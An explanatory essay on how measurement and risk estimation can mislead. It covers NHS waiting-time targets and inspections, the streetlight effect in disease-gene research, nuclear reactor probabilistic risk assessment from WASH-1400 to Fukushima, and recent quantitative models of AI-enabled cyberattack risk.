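| Equal bonus for both tasks | 5 | 5 | 25 | 4 | 21 |

The bonus only moves money from the hospital to the nurse, so it does not affect the net value. In the second row, she works harder than before and hits every target, but her work loses its value. The third row is the best, but the hospital can choose it only if it can measure both tasks.

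The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that neglecting the second task is disastrous. If an hour on either task were worth 3 regardless of the time spent on the other, the fixed wage would yield 24 and the bonus for the measured task would yield 30 − 4 = 26. The hospital should then pay the bonus, even though patients would go unwashed.

The other assumption is that effort on one task always comes at the expense of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the two tasks make each other easier, the case for rewarding the measured one becomes stronger. An A&E doctor who has to decide about a patient within four hours must also order the tests and make the diagnosis sooner. The eye clinic had no such overlap, because each appointment given to a new patient was unavailable to an existing one. Any organization with limited staff, including a group deciding which dangers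 of an AI model to test, can ask whether its measured work helps or displaces the rest.

### Evidence that the four-hour target saved lives

Gruber and colleagues studied how the four-hour limit affected patients. They had no control group, because the rule applied to every hospital in England, and no systematic records of waits from before 2004. They relied instead on the rule's abrupt cutoff. A patient who left after 3 hours 59 minutes counted as a success and one who left two minutes later as a failure, although nothing medical changes at four hours.

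Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 A&E departments between April 2011 and March 2013. A chart of the waits has a huge spike just before four hours. To estimate how the chart would look without the target, they fitted a smooth curve to waits of under three hours and over six hours and forty minutes, then extended it across the gap between them. Comparing this curve with the real one indicated how many patients the target had moved from over four hours to under four. They estimated that the target had shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for patients in that gap, and by 59 minutes for those it moved to under four hours.

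The effect on deaths was harder to study because patients who would have stayed longer tend to be sicker. Having them leave earlier would change the death rate among people leaving just before four hours even if the target did nothing for anyone's health. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate they would expect from this mix of patients alone and compared it with the actual rate. The actual 30-day death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, a 14% reduction, or about one fewer death for every 250 patients affected. After a year the reduction was about 3%.

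The calculation assumes that hospitals did not choose healthier patients to hurry. Gruber and colleagues tested this by applying the same method to patients' ages, which the target could not affect, and found no unexplained jump. The hurried patients did have slightly worse medical histories, but this would make the target look less beneficial than it was. The method also assumes that hospitals did not slow down the care of patients who would have left within three hours anyway, and several checks supported this assumption.

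The target also distorted decisions, as its critics had predicted. The share of affected patients admitted to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points. Many of these extra patients received little treatment there, and admitting them mainly served to end their measured wait. Total treatment costs over 30 days rose by about 5%, or roughly $43,000 per year of life saved.

Two comparisons by Gruber and colleagues suggest that faster treatment, rather than the extra admissions, reduced deaths. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, although admissions had risen no more in those groups than in others. On days when the wards were full, the target led to fewer extra admissions than on other days, but it reduced deaths by about as much. Gruber and colleagues acknowledge in their summary for VoxEU, a website where economists present research, that these comparisons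 do not establish cause.

Later research also links long waits to deaths. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than five million patients treated in England from 2016 to 2018. The study found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission.

These findings don't contradict what happened at Stafford, because Gruber and colleagues followed people who came to A&E. They could not have detected harm to a patient already on a ward that had lost its nurses, or to someone whose operation the hospital had cancelled. Their data also come from after 2010, when the limit was looser and outright falsification seems to have been rare. They estimated that staff had misrecorded fewer than 1% of times. The fairest conclusion is that the four-hour target was good for many emergency patients,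 but nobody has measured the harm to everyone else.

### Sending people to look

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but make them harder to game. They suggested auditing the data, keeping some details of the assessment secret until afterwards, and sending inspectors on random visits. To argue for secrecy, they cited Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis of death records showed that statistical monitoring could have identified him in 1988, but if he had known the threshold for an alarm, he could have kept his killings below it. Inspectors may also hear things that nobody planned to report. In the 1990s, children were dying at a high rate after heart surgery in Bristol, and an inspector who talked to the distressed staff there might have learned of the problem before it showed up in the statistics.

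After 2005, England's Healthcare Commission replaced the star ratings with a system in which trusts assessed themselves and analysts checked existing data for inconsistencies. Inspectors then visited a minority of trusts, choosing some because their data looked suspicious and others at random. Martin Bardsley and colleagues reported in 2009 that the targeted visits had uncovered undeclared failings about twice as often as the random ones. The data helped inspectors find failings, but they still could not safely ignore trusts whose data looked fine.

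After the Francis report, a new regulator, the Care Quality Commission, began sending large teams that included doctors, nurses and former patients into every hospital trust. They watched care on the wards, interviewed staff, held meetings with the public and returned unannounced. They judged whether services were safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. To decide where to go first, the commission built a tool called Intelligent Monitoring, which combined around 150 indicators into a risk score for each trust. The indicators included death rates, waiting times, and surveys of patients and staff.

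In a 2017 study, Alex Griffiths and colleagues compared these scores with the inspectors' later ratings. The scores did not predict the ratings, or even separate the trusts rated good or outstanding from those rated lower. Unreliable ratings may explain part of the mismatch. But the inspectors had studied much of the same data before their visits, which should have brought their ratings closer to the scores. A regulator that used the scores to decide which hospitals to skip would have missed some that needed inspection.

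Patients' comments did better. In 2018 Griffiths and Meghan Leaver combined the ratings and remarks patients had left on health websites and social media into a single running score for each trust, and found that the score was associated with the results of later inspections. People who post reviews are not a random sample, but they notice whether anyone answers the call bell, which hospital records rarely show.

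However, visits are expensive and easy to postpone. A 2024 government review by the physician Penny Dash found that the commission carried out about 6,700 inspections and assessments of all kinds of care provider in 2023, down from more than 15,800 in 2019. Some hospitals' ratings were years out of date.

### League tables and the four-hour standard in 2026

The eight-minute ambulance target ended in 2017. It had encouraged services to send several vehicles to one call, or a motorcycle that could not carry the patient, because the first arrival stopped the clock. For the most urgent calls, the new standards require crews to arrive within seven minutes on average and to reach nine patients in ten within fifteen minutes. An average gives managers no special reason to cut a response from 8 minutes 10 seconds to 7 minutes 59, and it rises with every extra minute a patient waits.

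The government has returned to something like the star ratings for hospitals. In September 2025 NHS England, the body that runs the service, published league tables of 205 trusts, which it updates every quarter. The rankings combine waiting times, finances and measures of care, including answers from the staff survey. A trust in deficit cannot enter the top two of the four performance groups, regardless of how well it treats patients. The best trusts gain freedom over their spending, and the worst can expect intervention. Ministers have also said that managers' pay will depend on results.

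The tables include more information about quality than the star ratings did, but they still reduce each trust to a single rank. Bevan and Hood had pointed out that a three-star trust could contain a scandalously poor clinical service, and a zero-star trust an excellent one.

The four-hour standard still exists, although A&E departments in England as a whole have not met the 95% level since July 2015. NHS England tested average waiting time as a replacement at 14 trusts from 2019, but ministers kept the old limit. They have since set lower interim goals of 78% by March 2026 and 82% by March 2027. These goals again tempt hospitals to speed up patients with minor injuries, which is the easiest way to move from 75% to 78% because the sickest patients often need a ward bed and wait longest. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine complained about this incentive in early 2024, after NHS England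 offered extra money to the trusts with the best four-hour figures.

In September 2026 the National Audit Office, the government's spending watchdog, issued a press release titled *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*. NHS England published a more positive headline the same month, *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026), which referred to patients dealt with within four hours. In November Lister (2026), in *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand*, an article for a campaigning website, dismissed the latest improvement as very small and visible only "from certain angles". The National Audit Office and NHS England could both be right, because when more patients attend, the number dealt with within four hours can reach a record while the percentage barely changes.

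## How early data narrowed the search for disease genes

Inflated body counts and altered ambulance times misled people because someone had a reason to distort them, but accurate data can mislead people too. Humans have more than 19,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins, and any of them might play a part in a given disease. Scientists looking for the right gene publish what they find and have no government targets to meet. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that a moderately promising early result can still keep these scientists from finding a better one. Their paper, revised in June 2025, is the most direct test of the streetlight effect so far. It combines a mathematical model, a laboratory game and forty years of research on disease genes.

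### Why a fairly good option stops people exploring

In the model, several people choose among projects. Each project has a low, medium or high payoff, and everyone knows the odds of each but not which payoff a given project has. In each of two rounds, people choose in turn and can see what others have picked, but they learn the payoffs of the chosen projects only when the round ends. Each person's payoffs from both rounds are added together, and people who choose the same project all receive its full payoff.

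Suppose five people face five projects, and each project yields 0 with probability 0.6, 4 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.1. An untried project yields 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2 on average. With no data, all the projects look the same, so each person can choose a different one without lowering their expected return, and the group learns more that way. They try all five, and each person expects 2.2 in the first round. In the second round, everyone takes the best project they have found. It yields 10 with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 and 4 with probability 0.9⁵ − 0.6⁵ = 0.51, or about 6.15 on average. Each person expects about 8.35 over the two rounds.

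Suppose everyone knows from the start that one project pays 4. A person who tries a different one gives up 4 for an average of 2.2, an expected loss of 1.8. In return, she has a one-in-ten chance of finding a project that pays 6 more in the second round, an expected gain of 0.6. So everyone takes the known project in both rounds. Each person earns 8, and the group discovers nothing.

Her choice is rational but bad for the group. If she found a 10, all five people would gain 6 in the second round, so her search is worth 3 to the group and costs only 1.8. She would bear the whole cost and receive a fifth of the benefit. An AI evaluator who builds a test for an unstudied danger is in a similar position if everyone else can use the results for free.

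| What people know at the start | What they do | Average earnings | Chance that they find or know of a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Try all five projects | 8.35 | 0.41 |
| One project pays 0 | Try the other four | 7.75 | 0.34 |
| One project pays 4 | All take it twice | 8.00 | 0 |
| One project pays 4, and they agree to explore | One takes it and four try the rest | 8.62 | 0.34 |
| One project pays 10 | All take it twice | 20.00 | 1 |

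People who know about a worthless project keep looking, but they earn slightly less than people who know about a project worth 4, because one of their five chances is gone. If people know about the project worth 4 and agree to explore anyway, they average 8.62 instead of 8, so the loss comes from how each person responds to the information.

The trap occurs only under fairly particular conditions. With these odds, and with 0 and 10 as the other payoffs, knowing about a medium project lowers people's expected earnings, compared with having no data, only if the project pays between 2.5 and about 4.3. Below 2.5, people explore anyway. Above 4.3, they still discover nothing, but they earn more by taking the sure payoff twice than they would expect to earn with no data. The high payoff must also be rare enough that searching isn't worthwhile for one person, but common enough that it is worthwhile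 for the group.

Competition weakens the trap because, when only a few people can profit from a project, latecomers have to try something else and the group explores more. Hoelzemann and colleagues think that letting everyone profit from the same project is a reasonable approximation for science, where the second paper to report a finding still gets about 79% as many citations as the first.

### The laboratory experiment

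In December 2024, Hoelzemann and colleagues had 180 students from a Vienna laboratory play a version of this game online. Groups of five looked for gems in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of hiding a ruby and a 20% chance of hiding a diamond. In one version, these gems were worth 1, 6 and 11, respectively. Some groups could see one of the gems before they started.

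In the main version, players could share a mountain without losing anything. Groups that started with no data found a diamond in every round that contained one. Groups that started with a ruby in view found a diamond in only 46% of such rounds. After adjusting for differences between sessions and rounds, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimated the drop at 56%. Seeing the ruby also lowered group earnings by 5%. It raised a group's earnings by 4.8 in the first period but lowered them by 8.0 in the second, when players had fewer discoveries to use. Seeing a topaz made no detectable difference, and seeing a diamond raised earnings substantially.

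The model predicted that nobody who had seen a ruby would explore, but these groups still tried about 45% of the hidden mountains, so real people fell into the trap less than predicted. Players who were more comfortable with risk were more likely to explore.

Other groups had to compete. When only three players could profit from a mountain, seeing a ruby no longer lowered earnings. It still reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points and the chance of finding the best gem by about 24 points, although the second estimate is imprecise. When only the first player to choose a mountain could profit from it, seeing a ruby had no effect on exploration or discovery.

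### What happened to real diseases

Tangier disease causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. In 1982 scientists found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, and much of the later research concentrated on it. They didn't identify the real cause, mutations in another gene, ABCA1, until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene, APC, in 1991. The two diseases had received similar numbers of papers.

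Two hand-picked cases are weak evidence, so Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They called the top 10% of these links high-value, the next 30% medium and the rest low, and counted finding a high-value gene as a breakthrough. They then grouped diseases by the value of the best gene scientists had found before 2000 and checked which diseases had a breakthrough by 2019.

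In their headline result, which covers 3,864 diseases, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that a breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely when the best early gene was of medium value than when it was of low value, and came an average of 2.8 years later. These figures match a separate analysis that leaves out diseases with 25 papers or fewer. The paper's main table, which covers 4,760 diseases with at least ten papers each, has smaller differences of 10.5 points and 1.7 years. When the researchers included diseases with as few as six papers, the difference in breakthroughs shrank to about 4 points, which could be due to chance. All these comparisons rely on the low-value group, which makes up only about a tenth of the diseases.

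The delay is harder to interpret because the average includes diseases that still had no breakthrough in 2019. Among diseases that did have one, the breakthrough took about nine months longer for those with a medium early gene, and that difference could also be due to chance. The data are better evidence that some searches failed to reach a breakthrough by 2019 than that successful searches took longer.

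Year-by-year records support the proposed explanation. After scientists found a first medium-value gene for a disease, the number of new genes they examined per paper fell by about 24% of its average level, and it had not been falling beforehand. This number also fell for diseases closely related to one with a known high-value gene, where scientists had more reason to expect another. That makes it less likely that they stopped looking because there was nothing better to find.

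Competition seemed to matter here too. Among the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers, a medium early gene lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 points. Among the quarter with the most, the estimated drop was 4 points, but this was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

### How mouse genes helped to identify the cause

Diseases with medium early genes might differ from the others in ways that make breakthroughs harder, so Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that many human genes have a close counterpart in laboratory mice. Scientists tend to study these genes first because experiments on mice are cheaper and face fewer ethical constraints. These genes appeared in papers about 2.6 years earlier than similar genes without a mouse counterpart.

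For each disease, Hoelzemann and colleagues calculated what share of the candidate genes with mouse counterparts were of medium value. The share was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. If the share is high, scientists who start with the convenient genes are more likely to find a medium-value one early. Hoelzemann and colleagues then estimated the effect of early data using only the differences between diseases that this share could predict.

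This method found very large effects in the same direction, with breakthroughs 60 percentage points less likely and almost 16 years later. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because they compare diseases that had a medium early gene with all the others, including the 58% of diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000. The method also assumes that the share of medium genes affects breakthroughs only by steering early research. That is doubtful, because a disease with many medium genes may have fewer excellent ones to find. The mouse genes add some support to the claim that early data misdirected scientists, but they don't reliably show how much.

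The database scores reflect the evidence available in 2020, and they rise with the number of papers about a gene and with any evidence from mice or rats, so a neglected gene can score poorly because nobody has studied it. When Hoelzemann and colleagues counted only the top 5% of links as breakthroughs, a medium early gene made a difference of just 2 points, which could be due to chance. The laboratory result is much better supported than the historical one.

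### Why scientists neglect some genes

Attractive early results are only one reason some genes are neglected. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) assembled 430 chemical, physical and biological features of human genes, including a gene's length and how much of its product appears in various tissues. A statistical model using only these features predicted fairly well how many papers had been published on each gene, with a correlation of 0.64 between the predicted and actual rankings. Adding the number of papers on matching genes in other species raised the correlation to 0.87. Many of the most predictive features affect how easily scientists could study a gene with older methods.

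Scientists also kept studying the genes they had reported early. Those reported by 1991 made up 16% of all genes but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of medical or biological importance, which justifies some of this concentration, but they received about thirteen times as much attention.

Better technology had removed many of the old obstacles. About 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full paper, but scientists already had data that could help them plan experiments on 83% of these. Stoeger and colleagues suggested that careers and grants help keep the old pattern going. For example, a junior scientist takes a risk by working on a gene that few colleagues know about.

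Later research found that neglected genes drop out when scientists write up their results. Modern experiments can measure thousands of genes at once, so they should reveal neglected ones. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 studies of gene activity that had together flagged 18,295 genes. The studies' titles and abstracts named only 161 of these genes, which were much better known than the rest. The limited space in an abstract does not explain why scientists chose the familiar ones. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes*, an analysis from early in the pandemic, similarly found that, among the human genes that large experiments had linked to the disease, scientists had so far ignored those that were not already relatively well studied.

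Fear of being cited less is a weak reason to keep studying popular genes. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. For papers reporting large-scale experiments, the genes' popularity made no clear difference to citations.

### Money reserved for neglected genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", meaning public projects that map a whole field instead of a few attractive parts of it. They also suggest that organizations delay releasing intermediate results unless a project looks excellent. Mapping helps, but Stoeger and colleagues found that the Human Genome Project, which mapped all human genes, had not been enough to spread research more evenly. Withholding results can work, but it is risky. In the example with five projects, hiding the 4 would lead people to try everything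 and raise average earnings from 8 to 8.62, but hiding a 10 by mistake would lower them from 20 to about 13.8. Paying people to explore avoids this risk because nobody has to hide anything. When everyone knows about the 4, paying each of the four explorers about 1.4 would be enough to persuade them.

Grants reserved for research on neglected genes work in roughly this way. *Far away from the lamppost* (Oprea, Jan and colleagues, 2018) points out that ordinary grants often do the opposite. Funders tend to support work on genes that scientists already know enough about to propose a specific hypothesis, so it is hard to get money to study a gene that nobody has studied.

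In 2014, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to break this circle by starting a program called Illuminating the Druggable Genome. A gene is "druggable" if a drug could probably act on its protein. The program focused on neglected members of three protein families that existing drugs already target widely. This was a sensible starting point in search planning terms, because success with related proteins improved the odds of finding something useful.

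The Illuminating the Druggable Genome program had a budget of $25.5 million for its pilot phase and $71 million for its main phase, which ran until 2023, according to a presentation by the program's coordinator (Sharma, 2024). The money paid for research tools, specially bred mice and a public database called Pharos, which classifies human proteins by how much scientists know about them. Scientists know almost nothing about the proteins in the lowest class, which typically have fewer than five papers about them.

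The program also reserved small grants for outside scientists. NIH's *Pilot Projects Investigating Understudied G Protein-Coupled Receptors, Ion Channels, and Protein Kinases*, one of its calls for proposals, invited applications only to study neglected proteins that the program had declared eligible. By January 2024, 98 of these grants had supported work on more than 120 proteins and produced over 60 publications. Twenty-nine of the recipients were new or early-career investigators, for whom studying an obscure gene is most risky. One team found that the protein RIOK3 plays a role in inflammation and worked with a company to develop molecules that bind to it as a possible treatment for lupus of the skin.

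The program clearly got people to work on neglected proteins, since the grants required it. Sharma also reports growing interest in the three protein families and says much of the grants' impact is still to come. But NIH did not compare the chosen proteins with similar ones it left out, so it is unclear how much of this research would have happened anyway. It is also too early to tell whether the program will lead to more new drugs than spending the same money on familiar genes would have. The NIH Common Fund's *Funding Opportunities* page for the program now lists no open calls.

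## Nuclear power: estimating accidents that have not happened

In the early 1970s, engineers who wanted to estimate how often a nuclear reactor's core would melt had no meltdowns to count, because none had happened at an American commercial plant of the current type. About 50 plants had run for a total of some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). That record was too short to rule out frequent meltdowns. If a core melted once every 67 reactor-years on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no melts in 200. At that rate, the 100 reactors expected by about 1980 would have had an average of three meltdowns every two years.

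### Designing against one large accident

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if the reactor loses its cooling water. In the 1950s and 1960s, American regulators had designers plan for a severe but well-defined accident, usually a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Designers added emergency pumps to replace the lost water and a strong building to contain the radioactive steam. Regulators judged whether a plant could cope with the break, and nobody had to estimate how likely the break was.

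WASH-740, a 1957 government study, estimated that the worst nuclear accident might kill 3,400 people. Congress wanted the figure because it was deciding how to insure the industry. The study gave no reliable probability for such an accident, so officials had an idea of how bad a disaster could be but not of how much effort to spend on preventing each way it could happen.

### Breaking an accident into smaller failures

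In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate accident probabilities. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a meeting at which Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, found Rasmussen's plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared attempt it. The work took three years and about 60 people, and cost $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the older commission in 1975, published the result that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400.

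WASH-1400 was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. This method estimates how often a disaster will happen by combining the probabilities of the smaller failures that would cause it. Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which start with a fault such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. To estimate how likely a system was to fail, they drew fault trees, which trace the failure back to individual parts and human mistakes. Nobody had records of a whole emergency cooling system failing in an accident, but engineers had records of failed pumps and valves, many of them from other industries.

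Suppose a fault that requires emergency cooling occurs once in 100 years. Either of two pumps can provide the cooling, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the core melts with a yearly probability of

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million.

But the pumps may share a power cable, or the same mechanic may have assembled both incorrectly. If the second pump fails one time in ten when the first has failed, the result is

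1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000.

The risk is ten times higher, although each pump is as reliable as before. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail, one of each main American type. They discarded physically impossible sequences of failures and then those too rare to matter. This left 78 sequences for the Surry plant in Virginia, which keeps its cooling water under high pressure.

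### Small leaks, human error and a pair of valves

Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. A break in a large pipe, which designers had prepared for carefully, contributed only about a twentieth of the risk at Surry. Leaks from holes between half an inch and two inches wide contributed about a third. These leaks were ten times as likely as large breaks, and the pumps used for them were not much more reliable than those used for large breaks. Human error also added to the risk. After a large break, for example, operators had to realign the emergency cooling system at the right moment, and their mistakes accounted for most of the estimated chance that this stage would fail.

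The analysis also found a cheap safety improvement for the Surry plant. Two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of pipes designed for about a quarter of that pressure. If both failed, the pipes would probably burst outside the containment building, giving radioactive material a direct route into the air. One valve could fail without anyone noticing, leaving the plant dependent on the other. The team calculated that testing each valve every month would make this accident about 20 times less likely.

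Rasmussen's team left out sabotage because they could find no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would try it, though they thought it would be difficult to cause a major release that way. They also compared reactors with other dangers in the summary, which was the part that most politicians and journalists read. It said that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people in an accident as a meteor was.

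### The Lewis committee

In 1977 the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's method and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated margin of error, a factor of five in either direction, was too small. They declined to estimate how large it should be.

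Their harshest criticism concerned shared causes. Control rods stop the chain reaction, and in one type of reactor a single rod failed to work about once in 10,000 attempts. Rasmussen's team estimated how often three neighbouring rods would fail together. If the rods failed independently, this would happen once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred affected all the rods, it would happen once in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, which is halfway between them on a scale of powers of ten, and got once in a billion.

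An ordinary average would have given once in two million, 500 times as often. The committee said the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". It is a good example of the arbitrary numbers Yankelovich warned against. NRC staff later made a better estimate for the whole shutdown system by using a real event, a test in Germany that found such a system out of order. Lewis and colleagues calculated that the new estimate made a failure four or five times as likely as the WASH-1400 figure.

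The committee accepted that expert judgement could be reliable. They pointed out that betting odds on racehorses are only opinions, yet match the results very well over many races. They trusted engineers' opinions about familiar parts for the same reason, but were more wary of opinions about events nobody had experienced, such as the steel vessel around the core bursting. They also noted that nobody on Rasmussen's team had simply guessed the overall chance of a meltdown.

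Others thought WASH-1400 was too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews for the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high and that its error range was too small by a factor of 13. Even a friendly review therefore found, as the committee had, that the study overstated its precision. Science Applications, which produced the review, had supplied data analysis for WASH-1400.

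In January 1979 the NRC accepted the committee's findings and told its staff to use the method with caution. One official recalled that this had "a chilling effect on the staff", according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history on the NRC's blog.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a fault at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cut off the water that normally removed heat from one of the reactors. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. The operators did not realize that cooling water was escaping through it. A misleading instrument reading suggested there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

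The accident restored WASH-1400's reputation, because the study had named small losses of coolant and operator error as major sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained only six months earlier that the NRC's research and regulation neglected both. The official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk assessment.

The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers more than its probability estimates. American commercial plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. If the chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of one happening in that time was only 2%. Even at the study's upper limit of 3 in 10,000, it was 11%. Rasmussen's team may have been unlucky, but the accident made their margin of error look doubtful.

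### Learning from accidents that almost happened

A very similar failure had already happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. On 24 September 1977, a disturbance in the water supply made a relief valve open, and it stuck open. As at Three Mile Island, operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency supply. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about twenty minutes the operators found the open valve and blocked it. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could expose the core. The company had still not sent operators new instructions when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.

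The Davis-Besse incident was a precursor, an event in which some but not all of the steps to a disaster occur. Lewis and colleagues had recommended analysing precursors in the same way as the accidents in WASH-1400. In the summer of 1979 the NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which uses reports of faults to estimate how close plants have come to core damage. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main purpose was to assess the risk from all American plants together, rather than from each one.

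The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) sets out two ways to score an event. If something has disturbed the reactor, analysts treat the failures that occurred as certain and calculate the probability that the remaining protections would also have failed. For Davis-Besse, this is the probability, given the stuck valve, that the emergency pumps would have failed or the operators would not have found the leak in time. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the reactor, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event normally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

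The plant with two pumps shows how this works. Suppose inspectors find that one pump had been broken for a month.

| What happened | Score if the second pump is independent | Score if it fails one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One pump was broken for a month, and no fault occurred | about 8 in a million | about 8 in 100,000 |
| A fault occurred while that pump was broken | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

In the first row, analysts multiply the chance of a fault during that month, 1 in 1,200, by the chance that the second pump fails, then subtract the small risk that was already there. The result is an estimate of how much the broken pump, which harmed nobody, raised the risk of a meltdown.

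Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied an early version of this method to about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They found 169 precursors and classed 52 as significant, of which about 38% involved human error. They found no clear link between the number of significant precursors and a plant's age or type. They warned that they might have missed some events, and that Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of their estimated frequency of severe core damage.

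The programme still runs, and in recent years its reviewers have screened 300 to 400 reports a year and set aside about 85% of them at the first stage. Anyone can search past precursors in a public database described on the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page. The reviewers do not examine reports about security, so the programme leaves out deliberate attacks, as WASH-1400 did.

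### Chains that nobody modelled

A fault tree can include only failures that somebody has thought of. Lewis and colleagues held that a complete list was impossible even in principle, and that analysts could at best show that their omissions probably added little to the risk. They disagreed about how far to trust such assurances. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could add up so many known and unknown accident sequences and be confident that the total was well below the level that experience had already ruled out.

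The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* objects that such studies ignore ageing, assume reactor vessels cannot fail and assume workers make too few mistakes. The objection about vessels does not fully apply to WASH-1400, which estimated the yearly probability of a vessel bursting at 1 in 10 million and calculated that a burst would have to be about 100 times more likely to matter. But nobody had data to support that estimate, and ageing turned out to be a danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

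The disaster at Fukushima in Japan is a harder case for defenders of the method. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of its backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of less than 6 metres, although engineers at the plant's operator had calculated in 2008 that one of more than 15 metres was possible.

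Rasmussen's team had modelled the loss of both outside and backup power and ranked it among the important routes to a large release. They had judged floods and tidal waves unlikely to change the overall risk, because American plants had to be designed to withstand them. The Fukushima accident followed a familiar sequence, but analysts had underrated a shared cause, a single event that could trigger nearly all of it at once. Because the plant was Japanese, the accident did not disprove the team's judgement about American plants. European regulators responded to the accident with "stress tests" of their own plants, a term they borrowed from banking.

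By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, one core had melted for every 2,900 reactor-years, compared with the WASH-1400 estimate of one in 20,000. The comparison is rough, because Chernobyl's design was very different from the reactors in WASH-1400 and the three Fukushima meltdowns were hardly independent. It still suggests that such estimates are more reliable for deciding what to fix first than for telling the public how safe nuclear power is.

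### Risk models for AI misuse

Since 2025, several groups have tried to do for AI what Rasmussen did for reactors. In 2025, Anna Wisakanto and colleagues published a general framework, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors trace routes from a model's abilities to possible harms, place the likelihood and severity of each in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. The framework makes the assessors' guesses easier to inspect but doesn't replace them.

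The French non-profit SaferAI made a more detailed attempt in December 2025. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Steve Barrett and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps taken from a public catalogue of hackers' methods, then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

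To measure what AI can do, the researchers used scores on two benchmarks: Cybench, which consists of problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. There are no data on how much more often a criminal succeeds when his AI model scores ten points higher on Cybench, so human experts and language models prompted to act as experts estimated this. The researchers then ran simulations that drew values from the estimated ranges to see how uncertain the final results were.

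The accuracy of the estimates matters a great deal because errors compound across the steps of an attack. Suppose an attack has five steps and a criminal without AI has an even chance at each. He succeeds about 3% of the time. If experts think AI raises his chance at each step to 70%, they will estimate that he succeeds 17% of the time. If the right figure is 80%, he succeeds 33% of the time, so an error of ten percentage points at each step makes the overall estimate about half what it should be. The experts' errors may also share a cause, since the experts have all seen the same benchmark scores. Several language models acting as experts may be even less independent than several people.

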